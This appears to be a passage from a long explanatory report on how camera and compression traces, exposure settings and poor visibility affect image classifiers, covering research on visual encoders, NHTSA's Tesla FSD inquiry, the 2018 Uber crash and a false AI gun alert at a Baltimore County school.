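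All these drops were measured on models from 2019 or earlier, so they don't show how much accuracy the strongest models of 2026 would lose. Recht's line cannot predict those losses either, because it comes from networks with original scores between 21% and 83%, and several networks in Neuhaus's comparison of training collections already scored above that range. New ObjectNet scores would need the same caution as SpuriVerse scores, because the ObjectNet pictures are also public.

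### Traces of the camera and the file

Some differences between collections are invisible. A camera's lens and sensor affect the fine texture of a photograph, as does the software that later sharpens, resizes or compresses it. The common JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail. Its quality setting controls how much is discarded, and its chroma subsampling setting controls how coarsely the file stores colour.

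Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the numbers that 47 encoders produce from an image retain traces of how it was taken and processed. Some were supervised encoders, which learn from class labels. Others were self-supervised, learning from pictures alone (often by matching altered copies of the same picture), or CLIP-type, learning from pictures with captions. The researchers saved each ImageNet picture with one of six JPEG settings chosen at random, ran the pictures through each encoder, and trained a simple linear classifier to guess the setting from the output. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with the best CLIP-type encoders, compared with 17% for random guessing. Its accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders.

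Camera traces were weaker but still present. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the camera and its settings. People photograph birds and kitchens with different equipment, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. To prevent this, the researchers covered the middle 95% of each picture, leaving too little for the encoders to recognise objects. They also kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate. Using only the uncovered rim, the classifiers built on CLIP-type encoders all identified the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

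The next experiment tested whether these traces affect recognition. The classifier labelled each picture by a vote among the most similar training pictures. Accuracy rose when only the training pictures of the same class shared the test picture's JPEG setting. It fell when only pictures of other classes shared it, and for some encoders the change was large. Accuracy was usually only slightly below normal when all the training pictures had a different setting from the test picture, or when the settings were random. So a change of compression does little damage unless it lines up with the wrong class. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that their setup was extreme, because they prepared a separate training set for every test picture.

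The same researchers found a similar effect with cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one picture of each pair to search for the other. Some encoders found the right picture almost every time when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the search picture. When they came from the same type, success could fall below 85%. Visible differences may explain part of this, since a 2004 compact camera and a 2022 phone produce different colours and detail.

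### Cramér's V and the link between compression and class

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause of these traces in the training data. If pictures of some classes tend to come from certain cameras or files, compression becomes a spurious correlation, and training rewards a network for using it. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association between two sets of categories to 1 for the strongest possible. Its usual formula is

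V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1))), where χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected.

N is the number of pictures, and k is the number of classes or of JPEG settings, whichever is smaller. The expected count is the number of pictures a cell would hold if class and setting were unrelated. Suppose there are 100 pictures of cows and 100 of camels, and 60 of the cow pictures and 40 of the camel pictures are high-quality files. The expected count for each of the four cells is 50, and each actual count differs from it by 10, so χ² = 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V = √(8/200) = 0.2.

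V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the standard set with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are small, and part of each may be due to chance. With so many classes, V would be about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k even if compression and class were unrelated, and Stojnić and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. Correcting for it gives roughly 0.04 and 0.05, so ImageNet-21k still has the higher value.

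Networks trained on ImageNet-21k held more information about compression and cameras, and this information interfered more with their recognition of objects. ImageNet-21k's extra classes seemed to weaken the bird-feeder shortcut, so a collection can be better on one kind of cue and worse on another. The two collections also differ in size and classes, and the networks' training settings differed slightly, so this comparison cannot prove that the link caused the traces.

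Stojnić and colleagues therefore varied the link themselves. They randomly assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 JPEG settings. They then re-saved each training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V roughly equals p in this design, so it is about 0.1 at p = 10%. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each value of p.

When JPEG setting and class were not linked, a classifier could hardly guess the setting from the network's output. It did better when the network had been trained on the untouched pictures, which is good evidence that the weak link ordinarily present in ImageNet affects what a network learns. As p rose, the network's output revealed more about compression. It also revealed more about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes, so the network had apparently become more sensitive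 to fine pixel patterns in general.

Weak links did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the original test pictures, but strong ones did. When the researchers compressed the test pictures by the same rule as the training pictures, accuracy rose with p instead. A developer who tested only on the compressed pictures would have mistaken the worst networks for the best. At p = 100%, the network's outputs for two sample classes were almost completely mixed, and the pictures separated more clearly by compression than by content.

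### Captions and camera settings in LAION

To test CLIP-type encoders, Stojnić and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 40 million captioned pictures from LAION whose files recorded camera settings. A program sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Some of the links between topics and camera settings are easy to understand. For example, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

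The researchers then drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. They described every picture by its camera manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, and varied how strongly each combination of these attributes correlated with particular topics.

| Subset | How they chose the pictures | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | Only the 40 commonest topics for each combination of settings | 0.396 |
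| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | Equal numbers from each topic within each combination | 0.166 |

Networks trained on the first subset were the worst at recognising objects and the most affected by camera differences. Those trained on the third were the best at recognising objects and mostly less affected by camera differences. There was no such clear order in how well a classifier could guess the camera settings from the networks' output.

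This supports the explanation for real camera traces too, but less firmly than the JPEG experiment does. That experiment changed only the compression and kept the same pictures. Here the researchers had to choose different pictures to change the link, and the mix of subjects may also have affected recognition. The LAION values can't be compared with the 0.047 and 0.067 for ImageNet, which describe different categories.

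### Removing the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried data augmentation as one of two remedies for networks trained on ordinary pictures. They randomly changed the colours of training pictures, blurred them or turned them grey. Blur alone reduced the effect of compression and resizing but only slightly reduced the effect of camera traces. All three changes together greatly reduced both effects.

The other remedy corrects an encoder after training by adding one layer that transforms its output. The first step trains a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed output. The second trains the layer to make the classifier fail, while keeping each picture's output close to its original values and moving the outputs of pictures with the same setting apart. The two steps alternate ten times.

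The table shows the results for a ResNet-50. Interference is the gap between the results with the favourable and the unfavourable arrangement of JPEG settings or camera types, so zero would be ideal.

| Remedy | Objects recognised | JPEG setting guessed | Interference from JPEG | Interference from camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Augmentation | 77.3% | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
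| Correction afterwards | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

Each remedy lowered recognition accuracy by about one point, and both together lowered it by 1.7. *Invisible Shortcuts* says in its summary that the remedies do not sacrifice performance, which is slightly too generous for this network. For encoders that other developers had already trained, such as CLIP, the correction left accuracy unchanged or improved it a little. With both remedies, a classifier could still predict the JPEG setting more often than the 17% expected by chance.

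The correction used only JPEG settings, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and cameras. Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, in which suppressing one shortcut strengthened another. Both results can be right because the shortcuts differ. A network can ignore the street behind a car and still use an object beside it, whereas compression and resizing alter the same fine detail.

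Augmentation also helped with unfamiliar kinds of picture. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic versions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from removing camera traces, because training on grey pictures also teaches a network to rely less on colour, which helps with pencil sketches. The later correction is better evidence of the effect of removing traces because it leaves the training pictures unchanged. It improved results on such test sets for many of the encoders most sensitive to traces, but sometimes worsened them for DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that had few traces to remove.

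The traces can also be useful. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and class were noticeably better at telling computer-generated pictures from real photographs, a task in which fine pixel patterns can matter more than the subject. Removing the traces from an encoder may therefore make it worse at detecting fakes.

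## Camera limits in the laboratory and in Tesla crashes

Camera settings leave faint traces in a picture and determine how much of the scene it records. Researchers have measured how these settings affect classifiers by photographing the same pictures repeatedly under different settings. US safety regulators are investigating a related problem, in which Tesla cars that rely on cameras have crashed in glare, fog and dust.

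### From light to pixel values

A camera sensor is a grid of cells that collect light while the shutter is open. Light arrives in separate packets, or photons, and each cell turns them into electric charge. The camera amplifies the charge and converts it into a number, roughly

pixel value = k × scene brightness × exposure time × ISO / N², up to a fixed maximum.

Here k is a constant for the camera, ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal, and N is the f-number of the aperture, the opening in the lens. A larger f-number means a smaller opening, so going from f/5 to f/16 cuts the light by a factor of (16/5)², or about ten.

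A cell saturates when it reaches its maximum value. Suppose that maximum is 255, and a white van would have produced 300 and the bright sky behind it 500. The camera records both as 255, so the edge between them is lost. Darkening the image afterwards can't restore the edge, because it turns both into the same grey.

Images taken in low light are noisy because photons arrive at random. If a sensor cell receives n photons on average, its count varies by about √n from one exposure to the next. That variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. A higher ISO brightens the picture but doesn't reduce the variation relative to the signal, because it multiplies both equally.

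A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres per second travels 8 centimetres in 1/60 of a second and 1.25 metres in 1/4 of a second. A wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background by a constant factor for every metre of distance. If the contrast halves every 20 metres, about 3% remains at 100 metres. A sensor cell that receives 1,000 photons has about 3% noise, so at that distance the object is hard to distinguish from the noise.

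In all these cases different scenes can produce the same pixels, which raises the lowest achievable error.

### Simulated damage and real photographs

The early standard test of such conditions was ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They used software to add 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet test pictures, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Their score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a 2012 network that scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7% in 2019. DINOv2, a much larger network from Meta, scored 28.2% in 2023, which still left room for improvement. The strongest models of 2026 may score lower still.

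Software can only alter light that a camera has already recorded, so Baek, Park and colleagues used a real camera to build ImageNet-ES for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used every combination of three exposure times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second), three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16) and three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000). They also took five shots of each with automatic exposure. The dataset contains 202,000 photographs.

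Across these 27 manual settings, the longest exposure with the widest aperture admits 2,560 times as much light as the shortest exposure with the narrowest aperture, and ISO changes brightness by a further factor of 64. Some photographs are almost entirely black or white, so the average accuracy over all settings does not estimate accuracy in normal use.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
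|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The best setting beat automatic exposure by 10 to 48 percentage points across the eleven models. EfficientNet-B0, which has 5 million weights, scored higher with the best setting than OpenCLIP-h, which has 632 million, did with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues chose the best setting by its accuracy on the test pictures themselves, which inflates the gains a little.

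Most of the models were less accurate under automatic exposure than they were on average under the manual settings, which is surprising because the manual settings produced some nearly black pictures. The studio setup may partly explain this, since a camera that measures the brightness of the whole frame will overexpose a lit screen in a dark room. Turning the lamps on raised ResNet-50's accuracy under automatic exposure from 30.0% to 34.4%, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

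Most of ResNet-50's errors under automatic exposure came from its training rather than a sensing limit. DINOv2-g classified 84.3% of the same photographs correctly, so at least that many contained enough information. ResNet-50 had not learned to use that information because its training pictures looked different from these photographs.

Training on simulated damage did not reliably help. When Baek and colleagues added two strong forms of data augmentation to ResNet-50's training, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. Another ResNet-50 with the same augmentation scored 11 points higher on ImageNet-ES than the plain version, but it had also been trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

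Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs from the studio worked better, raising accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% in a comparison without other colour changes. But the training and test photographs came from the same camera and screen, so the network may have learned the look of the studio as well as how to cope with poor exposure.

### Choosing settings for the model

Camera makers design automatic exposure for human viewers. Some of the photographs that ResNet-50 classified best were so bright that a person could hardly make out the subject, and the model misclassified others that a person could easily recognise. A setting may work well for a model partly because it produces pictures like those in its training set.

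Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, developed a method called Lens that chooses the setting for each scene and model. The camera photographs the scene with several settings, the model classifies every photograph, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence score:

chosen setting = the p that maximises (max over classes c of P(c | photograph taken with p)).

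The method needs no labels and leaves the model unchanged. A second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, was built to test it on pictures that, like most objects but unlike a screen, give off no light. Its 192,000 photographs were taken under six lighting conditions, with the same 27 manual settings and automatic exposure. The table gives averages over twelve models, which scored 90.7% on the original pictures.

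| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of the 27 settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting for everything | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture, in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

On the new collection, automatic exposure beats the average manual setting, as expected. Lens scores about 26 points higher than automatic exposure on both collections. But on ImageNet-ES Diverse it beats a single fixed setting by only 1.5 points, and for three of the twelve models it does slightly worse than that setting. The fixed setting has an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose it for its accuracy on the test pictures. Even so, much of Lens's gain there may come from avoiding bad exposures rather than from adapting to each scene.

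The hindsight figures in the last row are too high to use as a target. A picture counts as solved if the classifier is right on any of its 27 photographs, and with that many attempts some answers will be right by luck.

Taking all 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds. Baek and colleagues cut this to 0.16 seconds by using only the 18 quickest settings, and say this is fast enough for real-time use without a loss of accuracy. Accuracy did not fall on the bright screen, where EfficientNet-B0 scored 78.6% with the quick settings and 77.8% with all 27. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, its accuracy dropped from 39.6% to 31.4% with the quick settings, probably because the dimmer scenes needed long exposures. A car at 30 metres per second travels almost 5 metres in 0.16 seconds, so its successive photographs would show different scenes.

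Lens fails when the model is confidently wrong, since it then selects the photograph that supports the mistake. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tried to avoid this with a method called MVP. It compares the numbers inside the network with those that ordinary ImageNet pictures produce. Each photograph gets the score

S = −(average over layers of |m − m₀|² + |v − v₀|²),

where m and v are the means and variances of a layer's outputs for that photograph, and m₀ and v₀ are those for ImageNet. MVP keeps the few photographs with the highest scores, makes altered copies of them, discards the copies on which the model is least certain and takes a majority vote among the rest.

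With a CLIP model, MVP reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Lens alone reached 82.5% and 61.1%, and the best combination of Lens with a rival adaptation method reached 84.9% and 65.2%. MVP therefore beat its strongest competitor by two to three points. Im and colleagues recommend MVP mainly for static scenes where precision matters, such as inspection and surgery.

They also tested whether adjusting the brightness and colours of automatically exposed pictures could replace taking new ones. On ImageNet-ES, these adjustments lowered the accuracy of all seven adaptation methods they tried. They take this as evidence that later processing cannot recover light the camera failed to record. This is true of saturated pixels, but DINOv2-g's 84.3% accuracy suggests that the adaptation methods failed on many pictures that still contained enough information to classify them.

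### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Unlike a laboratory camera, a car's camera cannot wait for a better exposure or have the scene held still. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In mid-2021 the company began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision.

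The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry on 17 October 2024, after four reported Tesla crashes in poor visibility. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall.

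When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software that should detect when the view has become too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect as this software's failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, which is narrower than a failure to recognise obstacles.

Such a detector can work even when the cameras cannot show what is on the road. Sun glare may hide a car ahead, but it also visibly washes out the frame. Thin fog or dust is harder to detect, because the nearby road can look normal while a vehicle further off has faded into the background. According to NHTSA, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead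 or never detected it.

The warning has to come early, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres at 30 metres per second before touching the brake. But a detector that reacts to every patch of haze will produce many needless warnings, which drivers may learn to ignore. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the detector's threshold, its counts of correct and false detections, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. With these figures the agency could tell whether Tesla had trained the detector on too few such scenes or set the threshold too high.

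### What Tesla's update would have changed

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

NHTSA does not explain in its documents why the update would have made no difference in the other six. The new detector might still have missed the conditions, or recognised them too late to help the driver. Even in the three, the update might have given an earlier warning without preventing the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns cover the detector both before and after the update.

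The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In a separate audit, described in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA found numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Late reports, like missing ones, make the count at any given date too low.

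Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require the distance FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so those totals alone will not show that distance.

### The "Radar Saves Us" file

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In the fourth, it asked for emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier in the inquiry. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to changes in the degradation detector.

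The title suggests that someone at Tesla found cases where radar prevented a crash or would have. But the document's contents and author are not public, and it could equally be a proposal, a test report or one engineer's side of an argument. The test records would be more useful evidence, especially if they compare cars with and without radar in the same conditions.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. In another request, the agency lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about the system's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

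Tesla said in April 2025 that it had solved the glare problem with "direct photon-counting". The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary processing discards. It could not recover detail lost when a sensor cell saturates, or correct for light that fog or dust scatters before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in each crash.

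Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the ones on "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October 2026, described the inquiry as still under way. No recall, closure or public version of Tesla's answers had appeared by then. Some answers may never become public. In August 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), so the agency published none of it.

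### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Radar measures an object's distance and speed by sending out radio waves and detecting their reflections. A typical car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust far better than visible light does and are not affected by sun glare. But the smallest angle a sensor can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the sensor's width. For a radar 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or about 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. A simple radar may therefore be unable to tell a stopped car in the lane from a sign beside it.

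Lidar uses laser pulses instead and calculates distance from the time they take to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2.

A lidar pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away. Lidar works in the dark and gives a detailed three-dimensional outline, but fog and dust scatter its light too. Lidar would probably have helped more in the crashes with glare than in those with thick fog.

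Supporters of camera-only systems argue that people drive by sight, that cameras are cheap and that a second sensor creates conflicts the software has to resolve. A second sensor can't make an ideal system worse, since the system could always ignore it, but a real system needs a rule for combining the two. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss 10% of obstacles and give false alarms in 1% of cases with no obstacle, that the radar misses 20% and gives false alarms in 3%, and that their errors are independent.

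| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either sensor detects something | 2% | 4% |
| Both sensors detect something | 28% | 0.03% |

Radar reduces the number of missed obstacles only if the car brakes when radar alone detects one, and this makes needless braking four times as common. Needless braking can also cause crashes, so the disagreement over radar is partly about how often each sensor is wrong and how well software can judge which one to trust in fog or glare.

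Tesla's record does not settle how removing radar affected needless braking. The Brake Report (2026), describing a separate NHTSA inquiry, states that complaints coincided with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Drivers mostly described sudden braking in sunshine with shadows across the road. This counts against the claim that removing radar cured the problem. But reports then fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the part of 2026 covered, although Tesla had not restored radar to those cars. Better software may explain the fall, but complaints are an unreliable measure because drivers can stop reporting a familiar fault.

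快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, says that Tesla engineers warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It says he later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no suitable radar existed. If this second-hand account is accurate, the dispute was about the radar then on sale, not about whether a second kind of sensor can help. High-resolution radar has since become much more widely available.

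The most useful evidence about the nine crashes would be a comparison of detection distances. NHTSA has asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. If the cameras detect a stopped car at 150 metres in clear air but at 40 metres in dust, a Tesla driving through dust at 30 metres per second has too little room to stop, however good its classifier. It would have to slow down or carry a sensor with a longer range in dust.

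### The Uber crash in Arizona

Extra sensors do not help if the software mishandles what they detect. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
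|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
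| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. But each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It could not work out her direction from a single position, so after a label change it often treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

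The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 28 metres to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 1.4 seconds before impact. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but braking was held off for another second by a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

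The safety board named the test driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber reported that, in a simulation using the sensor data from the crash, the revised software recognised a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the time of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, but if the result is right, the sensors had recorded enough information to prevent the crash.

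## The bag of crisps flagged as a gun in Baltimore County

Uber delayed its test car's braking because it was worried about false alarms. Companies that sell gun detection for security cameras also worry about them, so they usually have people check each alert before the police act on it. On 20 October 2025, school and police officials checked an alert from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and cancelled it within two minutes. Armed police arrived 17 minutes later anyway and detained four teenagers.

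The software came from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. It searches frames from the school cameras for people and the objects around them. If it finds a possible gun, Omnilert's monitoring team looks at the image and decides whether to forward it. School safety staff then either validate the alert, which means calling the police, or cancel it. The school district bought the system in 2023 and has a three-year contract worth $2.6 million, according to The Baltimore Banner.

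### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos.

| Time | Event | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert | School district |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it | School district |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | School district |
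| 7:21 pm | The police send officers to the school | Students' lawsuit |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives | School district |

East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* gives the district's times, and IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* gives the dispatch time. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the police search, which contradicts the district's timeline.

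The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) lists Omnilert, the school district and the county among the defendants. The students allege false arrest, negligence and an unreasonable search, among other things. They want damages and a court order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on these claims.

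No one seriously disputes the false alert, the cancellation, the principal's call or the detention. The main disagreement is about what people knew. The principal told the state's Inspector General for Education that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says she overrode the cancellation. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that the students also allege the officers had the picture and did not review it before drawing their guns.

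### What the software responded to

According to the inspector general's report, published in November 2025, the software responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Contrary to the headlines, the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", as The Baltimore Banner quotes the report. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Allen told a local station that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to The Independent's *Cops handcuff student after AI tool mistook his bag of Doritos*.

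These accounts are compatible, and all three causes of failure remain possible. The alert came about 40 minutes after sunset, so the camera may have recorded little detail. But according to the lawsuit, the officials who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of crisps. If they saw the same images as the software, a sensing limit cannot be the whole explanation. The training pictures may have included too few people holding crumpled packets in poor light, which would be dataset bias. The software may also have learned a spurious correlation between hand position and guns, since people holding guns tend to hold their hands in similar ways.

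A stress test could separate these causes. Testers would photograph one person in the same spot and pose, by day and at dusk, holding a replica gun, a phone, a bag of crisps and then nothing. If the software flagged the empty hand, it would be relying on the pose. If it flagged the bag only at dusk, but people could still recognise the bag in those photos, its training would be the more likely problem.

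Omnilert's monitoring team made the same mistake as the software when it approved the image. The team's check was not fully independent, because reviewers see only images that the software has already flagged, and whatever misled the software can mislead them too.

### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school district and ten from the police. Most were not responsible for reviewing it. The district says it sends alerts and cancellations to other staff for awareness only, and that administrators should deal directly with the central safety office. In practice, anyone on the list could start a police response without going through the reviewers.

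The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The district said administrators had received in-person training before it switched the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove this.

The inspector general recommended that the district

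- review how many people receive alerts,
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and
- train executive staff and county police on the procedure twice a year.

The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. The report also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News. Training does little to fix that. Sending the alert to the reviewers alone, and telling the principal only once they have decided, would address it more directly.

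In October 2025 Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed", but after the lawsuit it said that what happened to the students should not have happened, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Both statements can be true if Omnilert designed the software to flag doubtful images and the failure came afterwards. The design still let a recipient act on an alert that the reviewers had rejected.

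### Were 99% of the alerts false?

According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, the inspector general found that 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The Baltimore Banner describes the finding differently, reporting that fewer than 1% of thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to contact the police.

The two statements don't mean the same thing. If the software detects the gun on a police officer's belt, the alert is correct but nobody needs to call the police. An alert that leads to a call can also be false. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School in the same county after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. The 1% figure measures how often staff called the police, although the share of false alerts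 is probably very high.

### Base rates and precision

Even an extremely accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when it examines enough images and real guns are rare. Suppose that 7,000 cameras, the number The Baltimore Banner first reported for the county, each supply one frame a second for ten hours a day. That makes

7,000 × 36,000 = 252 million frames a day.

If the software wrongly flags one frame in 100 million, it produces about 2.5 false alerts a day, or 454 in a school year of 180 days. Now suppose that one real gun a year comes into view and the software detects it 90% of the time. Then

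precision = real alerts / all alerts = 0.9 / (0.9 + 454) = 0.2%.

So about one alert in 500 is real. The next table shows how much better the software would have to be.

| Frames examined per false alert | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 454 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 45 | 2% |
| 50 billion | 0.9 | 50% |

All these inputs are assumptions. Frames a second apart are also nearly identical, so a bag that triggers one false alert will probably trigger several, and the system would need to combine them. A count of separate incidents is therefore more useful than an error rate per frame.

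Engel says the county has 12 false positives a day. He has an interest in a high number, but his figure is consistent with the inspector general's "thousands" since 2023. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so 12 a day would mean one false alert per camera every 790 days. Even at that low rate, if there were one real gun a year, only about one alert in 2,400 would be real, a precision of 0.04%.

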